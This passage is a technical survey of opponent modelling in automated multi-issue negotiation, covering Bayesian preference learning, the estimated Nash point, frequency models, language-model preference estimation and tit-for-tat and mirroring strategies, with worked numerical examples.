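Both sides did much better than with ABMP. The improvement over Trade-Off was smaller and went entirely to the dealer, while the buyer lost 0.01. Domain knowledge did not change the result. These experiments support the claim that an agent can learn enough from offers to find better deals, but the opponent always conceded fairly steadily, much as the model assumes.

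### Learning each weight and scoring function separately

The full method becomes too slow as the number of issues grows. There are n! ways to rank n issues, and if each issue has m possible scoring functions, there are mⁿ ways to combine them. This gives n! × mⁿ hypotheses, and the agent has to update all of them after every offer. With three scoring functions per issue, five issues give 29,160 hypotheses, seven give about 11 million and ten give about 214 billion. In Tykhonov's experiments, the full method ran in reasonable time with up to seven issues.

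Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore proposed a scalable version, which learns each part of the utility function separately. Every issue has its own list of possible weights, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and its own list of scoring functions. To update one issue's weight, the agent keeps everything else at its current average estimates, tries each possible weight, and checks how close the total utility comes to the predicted utility. It then applies Bayes' rule to that list of weights alone. It updates the scoring functions in the same way. With eleven possible weights and three scoring functions per issue, the agent needs only 140 probabilities for ten issues.

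After each offer, the agent has to calculate all its updates from the estimates it held before that offer. Otherwise, the parts it updates first would bias the rest. The agent does not update the weights after the opening offer, because it can learn only about scoring functions from that offer.

With this shortcut, the agent no longer tracks how the parts depend on one another. For example, an offer might suggest either that B cares little about price or that B prefers the middle price. The full method keeps these as separate hypotheses, so later evidence against one raises the probability of the other. The scalable version updates its estimates of the price weight and the price scores separately, so it cannot record that only one of the two explanations needs to be true.

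The weights also no longer have to add up to 1. The two-issue example shows how much this can matter. Suppose A considers the eleven weights from 0 to 1 equally likely for each issue, so it estimates both at 0.5. B again offers mid price with fast delivery in round 1, and σ is again 0.1.

To update the price weight w, A keeps the delivery weight at 0.5. The offer is then worth 0.5 + 0.5w to B, which matches the predicted 0.95 when w is 0.9. To update the delivery weight, A keeps the price weight at 0.5. The offer is then worth 0.25 + w, where w is now the delivery weight, and the best match is 0.7. Averaging over all eleven values gives about 0.82 for price and 0.70 for delivery. If A rescales these to add up to 1, they become 0.54 and 0.46, and A wrongly concludes that B cares slightly more about price.

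A makes this mistake because both estimates start too low to explain the offer, and it raises both. In the full method, a ranking that gives more weight to price must give less to delivery, so A cannot make this error. However, a negotiation over two issues is a harsh test of the shortcut, and an agent with so few issues does not need it.

Tykhonov measured the loss more systematically, using generated domains with 4 to 10 issues and ten values per issue. One measure was how far an agent's counteroffers fell short of the Pareto frontier in the opponent's utility.

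| Issues | Full method | Scalable version | Trade-Off | ABMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 8 | Not tested | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 | Not tested | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Where both versions could run, the shortcut doubled the distance from the frontier. The scalable version was still at most half as far from the frontier as Trade-Off. In the six-issue domains, it also recovered the order of the weights and, to a large extent, their sizes.

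Hindriks and Tykhonov used the scalable version for AMPO versus City, which has ten issues and 7,128,000 outcomes. The scalable version's advantage over Trade-Off was less clear in this domain, and both strategies stayed fairly close to the frontier. Like Trade-Off, the learning agent without domain knowledge made some offers that were considerably worse for both sides than earlier ones, but it still reached a deal with a higher utility. In Tykhonov's later measurements in this domain, the scalable version's average distance from the frontier was 0.11 without domain knowledge and 0.08 with it, compared with 0.19 for Trade-Off.

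Prior knowledge especially helps the scalable version, because that version updates each part using its current estimates of all the others. If A already knows that buyers prefer low prices, it has a sounder basis for learning the weights.

### Opponents that do not follow the schedule

Everything A learns depends on the assumption that B concedes slowly from its favourite outcome. Even an opponent that makes honest concessions can violate it. Suppose B's second offer had been low price with medium delivery, which lowers B's utility from 1 to 2/3. Under the false ranking, in which price matters more to B, the same offer would have a utility of 5/6, much closer to the predicted 0.95. A would therefore raise the probability of the false ranking to 0.97, mistaking a large concession on an important issue for a small one on an unimportant issue.

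The same problem can appear later, when B moves from mid price with fast delivery down to a utility of 2/3. Two offers give B that utility, so it has no reason to prefer either. Offering high price with fast delivery would raise A's confidence in the true ranking from 0.97 to above 0.999, while offering low price with medium delivery would lower it to 0.70.

An opponent that keeps repeating an offer causes more trouble. If B repeats its favourite outcome, both rankings stay at 0.5, because that outcome is worth 1 under each. If B instead moves to mid price with fast delivery and repeats that, the predicted utility keeps falling while the offer stays the same. At first the repeats support the true ranking, and its probability reaches 0.9998 by round 5. From round 6 onwards, the prediction is closer to 0.667, the offer's value under the false ranking, than to 0.833, its value under the true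 one, so each repeat lowers that probability. It is back at exactly 0.5 by round 9 and falls to 0.015 after round 10, which leaves A nearly certain of the false ranking although B has revealed nothing new since round 1.

Tykhonov observed a milder form of this in his experiments. He tested the model against four opponents: one that conceded in equal steps, Trade-Off, ABMP, and one that bid at random. He measured error as the share of outcome pairs that the model ranked differently from the opponent's real preferences. Before the first offer, the error was about one half. It fell fastest against the opponent that conceded in equal steps, which followed the assumed schedule most closely. Against ABMP, which makes large concessions early and small ones later, the error fell at first but rose somewhat towards the end, as the gap between the real and assumed concessions grew.

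The model learned more slowly from the random bidder, but it still learned something, partly because this opponent never made an offer worth less than 0.6 to itself. In the example, four outcomes are worth at least that much to B. Three of them have fast delivery and only two have a low price, so even random choices among the four give some evidence that delivery matters more to B. Random choices among all nine outcomes would give no such evidence.

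Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that an agent could recognise an erratic opponent because the probabilities of the agent's hypotheses would stay nearly equal. The agent could then hold out for a good offer. The repeated offers in the example suggest that this check is unreliable. With a small σ, A can become very confident of a false hypothesis, and it could not detect the error from the probabilities.

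Accurate learning also does not protect an agent from an opponent that concedes late. In another of Tykhonov's experiments, a Bayesian agent negotiated over a single issue on which the two sides wanted opposite things. When the opponent conceded at a steady rate, the Bayesian agent got 0.415 and the opponent got 0.585. When the opponent saved nearly all its concessions for the end, the Bayesian agent got only 0.102. With one issue there were no trade-offs to discover, and the agent kept conceding at a steady pace whatever the opponent did. A model of B's preferences can help A choose between offers, but A still needs a rule for how much to concede.

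The schedule fits worst when programs bargain in real time. Tykhonov had human negotiations in mind, which he expected to last no more than seven or eight rounds, and he did not assume a fixed deadline. At 0.05 per round, the predicted utility reaches 0 in round 20. An opponent that sends 3,000 offers in three minutes reaches that round in just over a second. After that, if A kept applying the formula, it would favour the hypotheses under which B's offers are worst for B.

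In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2012) studied models under these conditions. They point out that no opponent in practice follows an assumed concession function exactly. A slow model also leaves the agent fewer turns. They left out the full 2008 method because it was not designed for domains with more than 1,000 possible bids, but they included the scalable version and a faster variant from an agent called IAMhaggler. This variant ties the expected concessions to time instead of assuming the same step in every round. This avoids counting thousands of rounds, but A still has to guess how quickly B will concede as the deadline approaches.

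The Bayesian Agent that Baarslag and Tykhonov wrote for GENIUS has a cruder safeguard. It uses the scalable version and stops updating its beliefs once it has made eight offers, so it learns from only the first seven or eight offers it receives. Such a limit would help an agent using the full method in the earlier case, where the opponent repeats mid price with fast delivery. After eight offers, including the opening one, the agent's confidence in the true ranking would be 0.997, and it would stop updating before later repeats could undo this. But if B repeated low price with fast delivery in its first eight offers, A would stop with both rankings still at 0.5 and would learn nothing from any concessions B made afterwards.

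## From a model of the opponent to an estimated Nash point

Once A has estimated what each outcome is worth to B, it can look for the Nash point by checking the outcomes one at a time. For each outcome ω, A takes its own utility, which it knows exactly, and B's expected utility ū_B(ω), which averages over the hypotheses that A still considers possible. The estimated Nash point is the outcome with the largest value of

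(u_A(ω) − d_A)(ū_B(ω) − d_B)

In the example, this is the product of the two utilities. A knows B's scoring functions and is unsure only about the weights. The table gives the products for three probabilities that A might assign to the true ranking, in which delivery matters more to B. The probability is 0.5 after B's opening offer. It rises to 0.97 if B's second offer is mid price with fast delivery, and falls to 0.03 if that offer is low price with medium delivery.

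| Outcome | A's utility | Product at 0.5 | Product at 0.97 | Product at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price, fast delivery | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| High price, medium delivery | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Mid price, fast delivery | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Mid price, medium delivery | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mid price, late delivery | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The other four outcomes never have the largest product. High price with fast delivery, the true Nash point, has the largest product even when A has no idea which ranking is correct, and its lead grows when A sees B concede on price.

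### Why the expected utility is enough

A could instead work out the product under each hypothesis and then average the products. It would get the same answer, because its own gain from an outcome does not depend on what B wants. If hypothesis h has probability P(h), the expected product is

Σₕ P(h)(u_A(ω) − d_A)(u_B(ω | h) − d_B) = (u_A(ω) − d_A)(Σₕ P(h)u_B(ω | h) − d_B) = (u_A(ω) − d_A)(ū_B(ω) − d_B)

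A's gain is the same in every term, so it factors out of the sum. d_B is unchanged because the probabilities add up to 1. The outcome A finds by using B's expected utility therefore maximises the expected Nash product. This would fail if A were also unsure of its own utilities and that uncertainty were correlated with its uncertainty about B's.

Averaging the Nash points of the separate hypotheses is a different and worse calculation. Under the true ranking, the Nash point gives A a utility of 2/3. Under the false ranking, B has the same weights as A, and the Nash point is mid price with medium delivery, which gives A 1/2. If the two rankings are equally likely, the average is 7/12, and no outcome gives A that utility.

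A should keep aiming for high price with fast delivery as long as the true ranking has a probability above 1/8. If the true ranking holds and A aims for mid price with medium delivery, the product falls from 4/9 to 1/4, a loss of 7/36. If the false ranking holds and A aims for high price with fast delivery, the product falls from 1/4 to 2/9, a loss of 1/36. The first loss is seven times the second, which puts the threshold at 1/8. If A instead took the Nash point of whichever hypothesis is more probable, it would switch targets at a probability of 1/2, regardless of the size of these losses.

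The estimated Nash point can be an outcome that is not the Nash point under any hypothesis. Suppose three outcomes are worth the same to A, and B values them at 1, 0 and 0.6 under one hypothesis and at 0, 1 and 0.6 under another. If A considers the hypotheses equally likely, B's expected utilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so A aims for the third outcome, which is a safe choice under both.

Unlike the Nash solution, the expected product depends on the scale of B's utilities. Rescaling them under a single hypothesis leaves the Nash point of that hypothesis unchanged, but it changes how much the hypothesis counts in the average. If A divided B's utilities by 10 under the true ranking only, it would switch to mid price with medium delivery at even odds. The usual convention avoids this problem by stipulating that B's favourite outcome is worth 1 under every hypothesis. Maximising the expected logarithm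 of the product would remove the dependence on scale, and would move the threshold in the example from 0.125 to 0.17. But A would then have to evaluate every hypothesis separately, and it could never aim for an outcome worth nothing to B under even one very unlikely hypothesis.

### Large domains

Searching nine outcomes takes almost no time, but the AMPO versus City negotiation domain has 7,128,000 outcomes. An agent that repeated the search after each of 3,000 offers would have to compute about 21 billion products of the two sides' utilities in three minutes.

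Additive utility reduces the computation needed for the search. An average of additive utility functions is itself additive, so A can calculate once how much each value of each issue contributes to B's expected utility. At even odds, mid price contributes 0.25 and fast delivery contributes 0.5, so together they contribute 0.75. Once A has calculated these contributions, the number of hypotheses does not affect how much computation the search takes.

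A can also build outcomes one issue at a time and drop any partial combination that gives both parties less than another one does. Any choice on the remaining issues adds the same utilities to both combinations, so the dropped one would stay worse for both parties. This saves a lot of computation in domains where few combinations survive. A can also search less often, for example only when its probabilities have changed noticeably.

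### An opponent with an unknown fallback

The formula also requires B's reservation value, which A usually can't see. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveyed two decades of opponent models and found that every method for estimating a reservation value dealt with a single issue such as price. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) still works with a single price. It keeps a range for the opponent's hidden value and narrows it whenever the opponent firmly rejects a price. With several issues, A learns much less from a rejection, because B may just want a different trade-off.

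A can still assign probabilities to B's possible fallbacks. Suppose A knows B's weights and suspects that another seller has offered B terms worth 0.6. B would accept either high price with fast delivery or mid price with fast delivery whether or not that seller exists, so A can use B's average reservation value in the formula. The estimated Nash point switches to the second outcome once that average exceeds 1/2, which requires A to be more than 5/6 sure that the other seller exists.

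The average is misleading if B might refuse the deal. If the other seller's terms were worth 0.7, B would turn down high price with fast delivery, and both parties would gain nothing. The product would then be 0, but the formula gives a negative number. A would therefore give way too readily if it used the average, switching once it was 71% sure of the other seller when it should wait until it is 79% sure, the threshold if a refusal counts as 0.

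### How errors reach the target

Baarslag and colleagues call the information from an opponent model "inherently unreliable", yet Nice Tit for Tat depends on such a model for its target. In the example, large errors in the model can leave the target unchanged. High price with fast delivery remains the estimated Nash point as long as A's estimate of B's delivery weight is above 3/8, well below the real weight of 2/3. The scalable model's mistaken estimate of 0.46 in the previous section would not have changed the target.

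Beyond that limit, the target jumps. If B's second offer is low price with medium delivery, A's estimate moves to mid price with medium delivery, and the utility A aims for falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If they settle there, A's misreading of B's honest concession leaves both parties with 1/2 instead of 2/3. In a domain with many outcomes close together, the target would shift gradually, but still in the wrong direction.

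An agent can reduce the damage by limiting how much it learns from any one offer. *Game-Theoretic Solvers* does this by moving its probabilities part of the way back after each update, and it moves them back less as updates accumulate. If A moved only halfway from 0.5 to 0.03, it would give the true ranking a probability of 0.27 and keep the right target.

Repetition causes a slower failure. If B keeps offering mid price with fast delivery, as in the previous section, A lowers its aim in round 10.

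When A knows nothing about B's preferences, by contrast, it aims too high. Suppose A considers all 18 hypotheses from the previous section equally likely. It expects B to like middling values best, since two of the three scoring functions score them 1/2 and the third scores them 1. B's expected utilities range only from 1/3 to 2/3, so A's own utilities have more influence on the product. A aims for high price with medium delivery, worth 5/6 to itself and only 1/3 to B. B's opening offer largely corrects this by showing which price and delivery time B likes best, and A's target moves to high price with fast delivery.

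### When deceiving the model pays

If A's target depends on what B appears to want, B may pretend to want something else. In the example, pretending that price matters more would hurt B, because A would then aim for an outcome worth 1/2 to B instead of 2/3.

No other lie about preferences would help B either, as long as A assumes additive utility and a fallback of 0. B prefers only two outcomes to the Nash point, low price with fast delivery and mid price with fast delivery. A will never aim for the first, because it is worth nothing to A. The second gives A 1/3, but high price with fast delivery and mid price with late delivery each give A twice as much. To make A aim for mid price with fast delivery, B would have to convince A that each of these alternatives is worth less than half as much to B. That is impossible because one alternative includes the fast delivery and the other includes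 the mid price, so A will estimate that their values to B add up to at least the value of mid price with fast delivery.

B could gain by lying about its fallback, as with the invented seller in the section on the Nash solution. It could also gain by lying about its weights if more prices were available. Suppose the parties could agree on a price halfway between mid and high, which scores 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With fast delivery, this is worth 1/2 to A and 3/4 to B. If A were certain of the false ranking, it would think the outcome was worth 1/2 to B, so the product would tie with that of mid price and medium delivery. A's remaining 3% doubt breaks the tie in favour of the new outcome. B could therefore offer low price with medium delivery to get A to aim for a deal worth 3/4 to B. B would lose little if A accepted the offer, since it would still get 2/3.

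*Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (ANAC, 2026) gives a similar example. Anna and Bart are dividing a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas, and Bart has the opposite order. If both are honest, Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas, and they split the apples. But if Anna knows what Bart likes and pretends to love bananas too, she can "give up" the bananas in return for all the apples and cherries.

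For example, suppose each person gives the fruits weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, in order of preference. If both are honest, the Nash point gives each of them 2/3, for a product of 4/9. If Bart thinks that Anna's preferences are the same as his own, the largest product he can find is 1/4. Anna's proposal reaches that product, so it matches his estimate of a Nash point. He accepts 1/2 as a fair deal, and she gets 5/6. The lie works because Anna knows Bart's preferences and can choose among several divisions that look equally fair to him.

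The 2026 league rewarded agents for this kind of deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists 32 agents that qualified for the official competition. Each agent's score was its gain over its reservation value, as a fraction of the largest gain it could have made, plus a share of one extra point. The share depended on how well each agent's model ranked the outcomes for the other side, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent whose model scored 0.9 against an opponent whose model scored 0.6 received 0.6 of the point. Misleading an opponent could therefore raise an agent's score even if it led to a worse deal, so a high score in the league isn't proof that deception gets an agent better deals.

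### Measuring accuracy

The 2015 survey by Baarslag and colleagues separates measures of how closely a model matches the opponent's real preferences from measures of the deals an agent reaches using the model. For preferences over whole outcomes, the survey recommends counting the pairs of outcomes that the model ranks wrongly, as Tykhonov did, or computing the Pearson correlation between estimated and real utilities. Counting pairs takes a lot of computation in large domains. AMPO versus City, for example, has about 25 trillion pairs. The 2026 league used Kendall's tau-b, a correlation that compares pairs of outcomes and adjusts for ties.

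None of these measures tests the Nash point directly, and a model can score well while getting it wrong:

| What A believes | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau-b | Estimated Nash point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rankings equally likely | 0.95 | 0.89 | High price, fast delivery (correct) |
| The false ranking is certain | 0.80 | 0.65 | Mid price, medium delivery (wrong) |

Even with the weights the wrong way round, the correlation is 0.80, because A still knows that B likes low prices and fast delivery. The target jumps at a probability of 0.125, but the correlation is about 0.84 on both sides of the jump. An agent that aims for the Nash point needs to compare the two leading candidates correctly, while most other pairs of outcomes don't affect its choice.

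Another test uses a common measure, the distance between the agreed pair of utilities and the true Nash point. In the example, this distance would be 0.24 if the parties settled on mid price with medium delivery. It also depends on how both agents bargain, so it can't isolate the quality of the model.

### Counting instead of updating

Many of the alternatives to Bayesian models are cruder frequency models, which count how often the opponent offers each value and assume that the opponent likes the most common ones best. They also assume that an issue matters less to the opponent if its value changes often between offers. They don't need to predict how much the opponent is conceding.

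Suppose B opens with low price and fast delivery, then moves to mid price with fast delivery and repeats that offer. The frequency model wrongly ranks mid price above low price for B, but it gives delivery the larger weight because B has never changed it. High price with fast delivery keeps the largest product, whereas under the Bayesian model it no longer has the largest product in round 10. If B instead moves to low price with medium delivery, the frequency model gets the weights wrong in the same way as the Bayesian model, because delivery is now the issue that changed.

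*Learning an opponent's preferences to make effective multi-issue negotiation tradeoffs* by Coehoorn and Jennings (2004) uses a third approach, kernel density estimation. According to the 2015 survey, the method uses records of earlier negotiations to infer an issue's weight from the size of a change on that issue. An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent in an unfamiliar domain has no such records.

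In their 2012 comparison, Baarslag and colleagues took opponent models from competition agents and put each into the same bidding strategy. The strategy chose a target utility according to the time, found the outcomes worth about that much to itself, and offered the one that the model rated best for the opponent. They tested four versions of the strategy, which conceded at different speeds, against eight opponents in seven domains with 27 to 188,160 outcomes each. For comparison, they also tested the strategy with no model and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences. The 17,920 matches took nearly two months of computing.

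| Model | Average utility | Distance from the Nash point | Rounds | Distance without time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.729 | 0.244 | 7,220 | 0.237 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.726 | 0.247 | 7,218 | 0.240 |
| Agent X (frequency) | 0.726 | 0.248 | 7,231 | 0.244 |
| N.A.S.H. (frequency) | 0.726 | 0.248 | 7,198 | 0.240 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.718 | 0.254 | 7,004 | 0.252 |
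| Smith (frequency) | 0.716 | 0.250 | 4,745 | 0.240 |
| No model | 0.713 | 0.272 | 7,352 | 0.264 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.708 | 0.259 | 4,836 | 0.247 |

The first three columns of results come from matches with a three-minute limit. In the matches for the last column, the clock stopped while an agent was thinking.

The best frequency model achieved 84% of the gain in utility that perfect knowledge made possible. The scalable Bayesian model did worse than no model at all under the time limit, partly because it was slow. Without time pressure it did better than no model, but still worse than every frequency model. The Bayesian models did especially badly against IAMcrazyHaggler, which bids at random instead of conceding steadily as the models assume. Using either of them against this opponent lowered the agent's utility, while the HardHeaded frequency model raised it by 0.039.

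IAMhaggler's Bayesian model saves time by learning only from offers the opponent has not made before. That would prevent the error caused by repetition in the example. But Baarslag and colleagues suspected that it also made the model worse against opponents that concede slowly and repeat offers.

These results are inconclusive evidence against using a Bayesian model in Nice Tit for Tat. The strategy in the experiment never computed a Nash point and used the models only to choose among offers of similar value to the agent. Even with perfect knowledge, its deals were on average 0.244 from the Nash point, compared with 0.272 without a model, so most of the distance was not due to imperfect learning. Perfect knowledge added 0.041 to the agent's utility in the largest domain and almost nothing in the small ones.

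Competition agents still count frequencies. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes one that updates its counts after every offer and uses the resulting estimates of the opponent's utility to decide when to concede.

### Learning from what the opponent says

Negotiators also talk about what they want. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extends Hindriks and Tykhonov's method to use these remarks. A language model turns a remark into a simple signal, such as a preference for one issue. The probability of that signal under a hypothesis is the issue's share of the total weight, and the agent multiplies this probability by the usual likelihood of the offer.

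If B says that it cares about delivery, the remark has a probability of 2/3 under the true ranking and 1/3 under the false one, so it doubles the odds of the true ranking. After the misleading offer of low price and medium delivery, those odds are about 1 to 28. Two such remarks would raise them to about 1 to 7, almost exactly the threshold at which the target changes, and a third would restore the right target. With a σ of 0.1, it therefore takes several statements to correct a single misread offer.

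Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a negotiation between six parties over a sports facility, with five issues and 720 possible deals. They ran 500 trials of each method with GPT-4.1. The mean squared error of one party's estimates of the others' scores was 159 with offers and language combined, 189 with offers alone, and 163 when the language model guessed the scores directly. Adding language reduced the error for the party representing environmental interests from 324 to 201, but raised it for the mayor from 112 to 159. When every party used the combined method, all six agreed in 62% of trials, compared with 56% when they learned from offers alone. The method assumes that the parties are truthful, so a party could mislead it by lying about its priorities, with less risk than making misleading offers that the other side might accept.

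Language models do not necessarily form good estimates without this structure. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) uses dialogues in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. Each camper has one of six possible orders of priority. The paper scores the models' probabilities by their mean squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. Giving all six orders the same probability scores 0.139. A system that combined a language model with Bayesian updating scored 0.085, and a small model trained to imitate it scored 0.114. A much larger model working from a prompt scored 0.194, which is worse than giving all six orders the same probability.

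Their system chooses the division with the largest sum of its own utility and the other camper's expected utility, rather than the largest product. In the running example, maximising the sum would select high price with fast delivery whenever the true ranking had a nonzero probability. It would therefore still select that deal after the misleading offer, but this rule requires treating A's and B's units of utility as comparable.

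A good estimate is also of little use to an agent that doesn't act on it. On 116 of the turns Cui and Lin examined, the small model gave the correct order the highest probability, but on 67 of those turns it didn't take the action its probabilities implied. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when two language models negotiated ten terms of a car sale. In some trials, one side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The informed models described those priorities accurately in their reasoning, but often conceded on them without asking for enough in return. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell. Final deals depended more on the first price mentioned than on what either side valued. The experiments used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and later models may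 do better. An agent that calculates the Nash point from its probabilities avoids this particular failure, because its estimate directly determines its target.

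## Copying the opponent's concessions without a reference point

An agent can reciprocate without a target. The simplest way is to move about as far as the opponent moved in its latest offer. This doesn't require an estimate of the Nash point, or even a model of the opponent.

### Imitating one issue at a time

In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings defined three tactics that each set an agent's next offer on one issue, such as price, by imitating the opponent's earlier offers on that issue. They had in mind software agents that would negotiate services between departments of British Telecom, such as the design of a customer's network.

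Let a(k) be A's kth offer on the issue and b(k) be B's, with A offering first in each round. The tactics are:

- Relative tit for tat: a(k) = a(k − 1) × b(k − δ − 1) / b(k − δ)
- Random absolute tit for tat: a(k) = a(k − 1) + b(k − δ − 1) − b(k − δ) ± r
- Averaged tit for tat: a(k) = a(k − 1) × b(k − γ − 1) / b(k − 1)

Relative tit for tat copies the percentage by which B changed its offer, and absolute tit for tat copies the change in dollars or days. The lag δ is 1 if A responds to B's latest change and larger if it responds to an earlier one. The random amount r keeps the agents from getting stuck. Averaged tit for tat uses B's last γ changes, so with γ = 1 it is the same as relative tit for tat with a lag of 1. If a formula gives a value outside A's acceptable range, A offers the nearest value inside it.

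Faratin and colleagues recommended imitation for agents that are under little pressure to agree and want to avoid exploitation. An agent can also take a weighted average of an imitative tactic and one that concedes as time passes.

The three tactics can lead to very different prices. Lee and Chang (2008), in *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, describe a buyer who opens at $100 and adds $10 each round. The seller opens at $300, drops to $290, and then uses relative tit for tat. The seller's price falls to $171 in round 9, and the buyer accepts. With absolute tit for tat and no random part, the two would have met at $200, halfway between their opening offers.

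The seller does badly because $10 is a larger percentage of a low price than of a high one. When the seller multiplies the successive ratios, all but the first and last of the buyer's offers cancel out, which leaves

a(k) = a(2) × b(1) / b(k − 1)

The seller's price therefore reaches $200, a drop of $100, when the buyer has raised the offer by only $45, to $145. Lee and Chang proved that a seller using this tactic always reaches the midpoint before the buyer does. A buyer who uses it usually gains from the same effect.

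The result also depends on where the price scale starts. If every offer included a fixed $100 tax, the seller would reach the midpoint only after the buyer had conceded $60, although the tax wouldn't change what the two are bargaining over. The Nash solution avoids this dependence because it is scale invariant.

Averaged tit for tat is even worse for the seller. Each round, it copies the buyer's total change over the last γ steps rather than the average, so the seller ends up copying each of the buyer's steps γ times. In Lee and Chang's example with γ = 3, the price has fallen to $130 by round 7. If the seller had the $150 minimum from the previous example, only that limit would have kept the price from falling below $150.

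### Matching offers without knowing their value

These tactics don't take the opponent's preferences into account. Suppose A and B use absolute tit for tat on each issue, without the random part. A opens with high price and late delivery, and B with low price and fast delivery. B moves to mid price and then to medium delivery, and A matches each move. They settle on mid price with medium delivery, although both would prefer high price with fast delivery. To get there, B would have had to give way completely on price and A on delivery. Matching concessions issue by issue doesn't lead to such a trade.

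Lee and Chang therefore also applied the tactics to whole offers. The agent measures how much better or worse the opponent's latest offer is for it, calculates a target utility from that change, and chooses an offer close to the target. This allows trade-offs between issues, but relative tit for tat can then fail completely. B's opening offer is worth 0 to A, and its next offer, a mid price with fast delivery, is worth 1/3. The ratio of the first value to the second is 0, so A's target utility would drop from 1 to 0 after a single concession.

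Absolute tit for tat would lower A's target to 2/3, which is more sensible. But A would give up 1/3 in return for a step in which B gave up only 1/6. Lee and Chang see this mismatch as an opportunity, since each side can look for steps where it gives up little and helps the other a lot. An agent has to know something about the other's preferences to find such steps deliberately.

One study tested six tactics on 26,244 combinations of preferences over two issues. Boulware, which concedes almost nothing until the deadline is close, had the highest average utility. Absolute tit for tat came second, relative tit for tat fourth and averaged tit for tat last. When both sides used absolute tit for tat, they got about 0.63 each. When Boulware faced absolute tit for tat, it got only 0.48 and its opponent got 0.74. These averages leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, which favours stubborn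 tactics. Researchers are still developing strategies that reciprocate without a model of the opponent. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) extends one such strategy to more than two parties.

### Six kinds of move

An agent has to consider both sides' utilities to judge what the opponent is doing. Tykhonov sorts moves by how a party's new offer compares with its previous one. Four of his six classes come from Bosse and Jonker, and he added the other two, nice and silent moves. In the examples below, B is the party making the move.

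| Move | Utility for the party moving | Utility for the other party | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Same | Same | B repeats its offer |
| Nice | Same | Rises | Low price, medium delivery → high price, fast delivery |
| Concession | Falls | Rises | Mid price, medium delivery → high price, medium delivery |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | Mid price, medium delivery → mid price, fast delivery |
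| Fortunate | Rises | Rises | Mid price, medium delivery → high price, fast delivery |
| Unfortunate | Falls | Falls | Mid price, medium delivery → low price, late delivery |

A move that lowers only the mover's utility also counts as a concession, since the mover can fairly claim to have given something up.

In AMPO versus City, unfortunate moves made up 36% to 37% of the Trade-Off strategy's moves against a random bidder and 27% to 32% against ABMP. ABMP made none there. The two parties want opposite things on every issue, and ABMP concedes on all of them at once, so each of its steps helps the other side. When preferences are opposed in this way, an agent can make an unfortunate move only by taking something back on one issue while conceding on another. An agent that looks for good trade-offs will therefore sometimes make unfortunate moves by accident.

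A can see from its own utilities whether B's latest offer is better or worse for A. If the offer is worse, A needs an estimate of B's utilities to tell whether B was being selfish or tried to concede and failed.

### Mirroring a move and then improving the offer

The Mirroring Strategy, which Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov introduced in 2009, uses a Bayesian model to make that distinction. *Using opponent models for efficient negotiation* (2009) gives the model two jobs, finding efficient offers and guarding against exploitation. Tykhonov's thesis sets out the procedure in full. The agent opens with its own favourite outcome. After each offer from the opponent that it doesn't accept, it takes four steps:

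1. Update the model of the opponent's preferences.
2. Classify the opponent's move by its effect on the agent's own utility and on the opponent's estimated utility.
3. Mirror the move to get a pair of utilities for the next offer.
4. Among the outcomes that give the agent itself that utility, offer the one that the model rates best for the opponent.

If the mirrored offer would be worth less to the agent than its reservation value, the agent ends the negotiation.

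Tykhonov describes the mirroring as a reflection in the diagonal line where both utilities are equal. A's reply changes A's utility by as much as B's move changed B's, and changes B's utility by as much as B's move changed A's. Suppose for now that A knows B's preferences. B moves from low price and fast delivery to mid price and fast delivery, which lowers B's utility by 1/6 and raises A's by 1/3. A replies with a move that lowers its own utility by 1/6 and raises B's by 1/3. Starting from high price and late delivery, worth 1 to A and 0 to B, this leads exactly to high price and medium delivery.

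For concessions and selfish moves, the algorithm printed in the thesis reverses the sign of each change instead of exchanging the two changes as described above. A would then give up the 1/3 it gained, and the mirrored offer would be mid price with late delivery. Step 4 would replace this with high price and fast delivery, which is also worth 2/3 to A but raises B's utility from 1/6 to 2/3. The two versions can lead to quite different offers. The rest of this section uses the reflection.

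The strategy's main advantage is how it handles an unfortunate move. Suppose B next offers low price with medium delivery, meaning to concede, but both sides' utilities fall by 1/6. If A simply mirrored this move, it would offer mid price with late delivery, which is worse for both sides than A's last offer. Step 4 again changes this to high price with fast delivery. A therefore makes a real concession in response to B's failed one, and A's new offer is worth as much to B as the offer B has just made.

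A selfish move usually gets a selfish reply, unless A's previous offer was inefficient, in which case step 4 can still improve it for B. Tykhonov thinks it is reasonable to give the opponent the benefit of the doubt then, because the inefficient offer shows that A's model was wrong.

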